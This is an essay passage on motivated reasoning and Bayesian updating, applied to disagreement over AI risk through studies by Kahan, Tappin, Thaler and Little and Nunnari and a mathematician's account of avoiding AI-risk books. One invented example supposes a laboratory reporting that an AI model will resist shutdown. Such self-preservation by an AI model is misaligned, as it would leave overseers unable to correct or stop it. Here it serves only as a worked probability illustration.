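Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that experiments like this one change more than participants' motives. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), they apply the objection to Kahan's study. When Kahan switched which side the results favored, he also switched whether the results fit what participants already believed. Someone who has long thought climate skeptics are closed-minded has a reason to doubt a test that rates those skeptics as open-minded. Similarly, a dieter whose scales show an overnight loss of 20 kilos will doubt the scales, even if the number is welcome.

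In an invented example, a laboratory reports that a new AI model will resist being shut down. Two people read the report, and neither wants it to be true or false. Before reading it, the worrier thought there was an 80% chance that the model would resist, and the skeptic thought there was a 10% chance. Both think there is a 50% chance that the laboratory is reliable. A reliable laboratory always reports the truth, and an unreliable one is equally likely to publish an alarming report or a reassuring one.

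The skeptic thinks a reliable laboratory had only a 10% chance of publishing this report, while an unreliable one had a 50% chance. The skeptic's credence that this laboratory is reliable therefore falls from 50% to about 17%. The worrier puts the two chances at 80% and 50%, so the same calculation raises the worrier's credence from 50% to about 62%.

| | Worrier | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the laboratory is reliable, after an alarming report | 62% | 17% |
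| Credence that the laboratory is reliable, after a reassuring report | 29% | 64% |
| Credence that the model will resist shutdown, after an alarming report | 92% | 25% |

The first two rows have the same pattern as Kahan's results, although both readers followed Bayes' rule exactly and neither had a motive. The last row may be more surprising, because the skeptic now thinks the laboratory is probably unreliable but has still gone from 10% to 25% on the main question. A worrier who heard only the skeptic's complaints about the laboratory would think the skeptic had ignored the evidence.

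Tappin and colleagues mention a real case like this, a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which people read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticized the research more than the other readers did, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of getting the disease.

Different priors could lead a skeptic to find fault with an alarming survey but accept a reassuring one, or a worrier to do the reverse, even though this may look like a double standard of proof. Either person may still be biased, since the priors may themselves come from years of wishful thinking. Kahan's participants may well have been biased too, but his experiment can't separate bias from different priors. Kahan was aware of the general problem, and *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* sets out a design meant to distinguish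 political motive from truth-seeking Bayesian reasoning.

Tappin and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which they could calculate what an unbiased person should believe. In the first, 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each judgment they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be correct two times out of three. Someone who began at 50% and saw TRUE should therefore move to 67%. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct figures, and there was little sign that they were more partisan.

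This conflicts with Kahan's suggestion that clever people are more prone to motivated reasoning, although a single word of known reliability is much easier to weigh than a report about AI. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that more complex topics bring out more motivated reasoning, and that higher cognitive ability sometimes makes it worse. AI risk is a complex topic, so the cleverness of many people on both sides is not much reassurance that they are avoiding motivated reasoning.

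### A message that should teach nobody anything

The economist Michael Thaler found a way around the problem of priors. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes a procedure with three steps:

1. A participant answers a factual question with a number, chosen so that the true answer seems equally likely to be above or below it. This is the median of the participant's beliefs.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. True News is always right and Fake News is always wrong. The participant sees a message that the answer is greater than their guess, or that it is less, but doesn't see which source sent it.
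3. The participant estimates the chance that the message came from True News.

One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, which was 53. Suppose a Republican guesses 70 and sees the message "greater than". By the Republican's own account, there was a 50% chance that the answer was above 70, so True News had a 50% chance of sending this message. Fake News would send it only if the answer was below 70, which also had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message gives no information about whether it came from True News or Fake News.

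A Democrat who guesses 40 likewise sees a message saying that the answer is greater than or less than 40. In the laboratory example, this would be like replacing the worrier's 80% and the skeptic's 10% with 50% for both. An unbiased person should therefore trust "greater than" and "less than" equally, whatever their prior. If Republicans trust "greater than" more, a difference in priors can't explain it, but wanting crime to have risen under Obama could.

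Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 1,300 people who finished, he analyzed the 987 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus. The questions covered nine political topics, including climate change, immigration and gun laws.

On average, participants thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that didn't (roughly 62% versus 53%). Thaler found the effect on eight of the nine topics, and it was larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell between those two levels. A second experiment a year later gave the same main results.

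Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics. This makes sense if their errors already leaned toward the answers they wanted. When someone has guessed too high because they want the number to be high, the Fake News message is that it is even higher.

The procedure assumes that a participant's first guess is their real midpoint. But a participant might guess quickly, think harder on seeing the message, and only then arrive at a view closer to their party's. Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about welcome messages. They spent 14.6 seconds on those and 14.8 on unwelcome ones. The results were also similar when a guess lay exactly halfway between the participant's own upper and lower bounds, which suggests that lopsided beliefs didn't cause them.

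A gap of 9 points is modest. In odds, 62% and 53% differ by a factor of about 1.45, while the final median estimates of the worriers and skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration differ by a factor of about 200. It would take about 14 distortions of this size, all in the same direction and each building on the last, to explain that disagreement, so a single one would explain almost none of it. Thaler didn't test whether distortions accumulate this way, but people who follow the AI debate see many more than 14 pieces of news.

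He compared participants' motives, as his experiment measured them, with their political beliefs. Motive accounted for 13% of the variation in beliefs, compared with 7% for age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics of the participant's home state combined. A critic who attributes an opponent's whole position to motive is claiming that motive explains far more than 13% of the variation.

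### Evaluating and arguing

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people received information. An unbiased person should reach the same conclusion from the same facts, whichever came first. They chose this test because it used more natural information than a message that the truth is above or below one's guess, which real news hardly ever resembles.

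In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari had people consider real American ballot propositions. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposition and then read reasons for or against it, while others read the reasons first. If loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, endorsements should have mattered more when they came first. The results showed no sign of this.

In the second experiment, people argued for or against a proposition, with sides assigned at random. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start.

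Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. If this carries over to AI, motivated reasoning is most a concern among people who argue about AI for a living, at both safety organizations and AI companies, and may be much less of a problem among members of the public who answer surveys. Anyone preparing to accuse an opponent of motivated reasoning is also about to argue, so they might check their own reading of the evidence for it too.

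### Testing AI worriers and skeptics

Two studies of opinion about AI risk are close to this subject, but they measure whether people changed their minds, not what they wanted to believe. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after an event about Soares's own book. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk afterward was 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

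A worrier could say that the newcomers had finally heard the arguments, a skeptic could say that a persuasive author had swayed them, and the results would fit either explanation. The experts' reaction is no easier to interpret, because people who already know an argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again, with or without a motive. The same difficulty applies to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which also compares opinions before and after, in this case AI experts' agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

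Thaler's procedure could do better. He points out that experimenters can use it with any factual question that has a numerical answer. They couldn't ask for the probability of extinction, because the computer has to know the true answer to decide which message is false. But they could ask what percentage of researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, how many nuclear warheads are in service, or how much carbon dioxide, in tonnes, machines removed from the air in 2024. "Greater than" would be the alarming message for the first two questions and the reassuring one for the third.

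Using all three subjects would test the charge of selective neglect as well as motive in general, because different wishes would produce different patterns:

| What the participant wants to be true | More trusted messages about AI | More trusted messages about climate and nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | neither kind | neither kind |
| AI is the greatest danger | alarming | reassuring |
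| Other dangers are greater than AI | reassuring | alarming |
| Every danger is as bad as it looks | alarming | alarming |

Someone who is merely gloomy belongs in the first row, because their gloom is already in their guesses.

The hard part would be knowing what people want to be true. Researchers can fairly safely assume that a Republican would like crime to have risen under Obama. But a worrier might want AI to be dangerous because their reputation depends on it, or safe because they have children. If the worriers were split evenly between these two wishes, the average gap could be zero even though every one of them was biased. Researchers would have to ask about careers, money and families, and predict the direction of each person's bias in advance. Even a clear result would concern facts related to the dispute, not p(doom) itself.

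### A mathematician on his own avoidance

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change. He knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about AI. Part of him had resisted thinking about it because he feared the duties it might bring. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

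He remembers treating Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* the same way. Someone had told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, so he never read it and went on eating meat. For similar reasons, he put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI. Then another mathematician gave him a copy at a conference dinner, and he finished it within 24 hours.

None of the experiments above would have detected this. Thaler showed every participant the message, but Gowers had avoided the messages. Thaler notes more consistent evidence that people avoid unwelcome information than that they misjudge it once they have it. Avoidance can also preserve a mistaken belief without any faulty reasoning. Gowers says his arguments against worrying about AI had mostly been the first ones that come to mind, which people who know the subject answered long ago.

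His admission is better evidence of motive than an opponent's accusation, because he knows what he felt, while an opponent can only guess, and the admission is slightly embarrassing to make up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people who had avoided the subject out of fear would publicly admit to it, and that 0.2% of people who hadn't would make the same admission. The likelihood ratio is 25, which would raise a reader's credence that he had avoided the subject out of fear from 0.3 to 0.91. Opponents make accusations much more freely. If they would accuse 60% of those who had avoided the subject out of fear and 50% of those who hadn't, the ratio is only 1.2.

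A reader might discount the admission a little, because people misremember their motives and a story about changing one's mind can be persuasive. Gowers does hope to nudge readers toward taking the problem seriously, but he also says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. His account of himself fits what happened when he later cut down on meat because of climate change. He found that he cared more about animal welfare than before, perhaps because caring about it now required less change to his diet.

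None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. Gowers would have feared new duties whether the books he was avoiding contained good arguments or bad ones, so his fear isn't evidence about the quality of those arguments. But his admission does mean that anyone who had relied on his earlier lack of worry should give it little weight, because it didn't come from examining the case.

People who worry about AI risk can make the same kind of admission, as Zarkesh did after leaving Anthropic. If a safety researcher admitted to avoiding skeptics' books for fear of finding out that their career had been wasted, that would likewise be no evidence either way about whether the skeptics are right.
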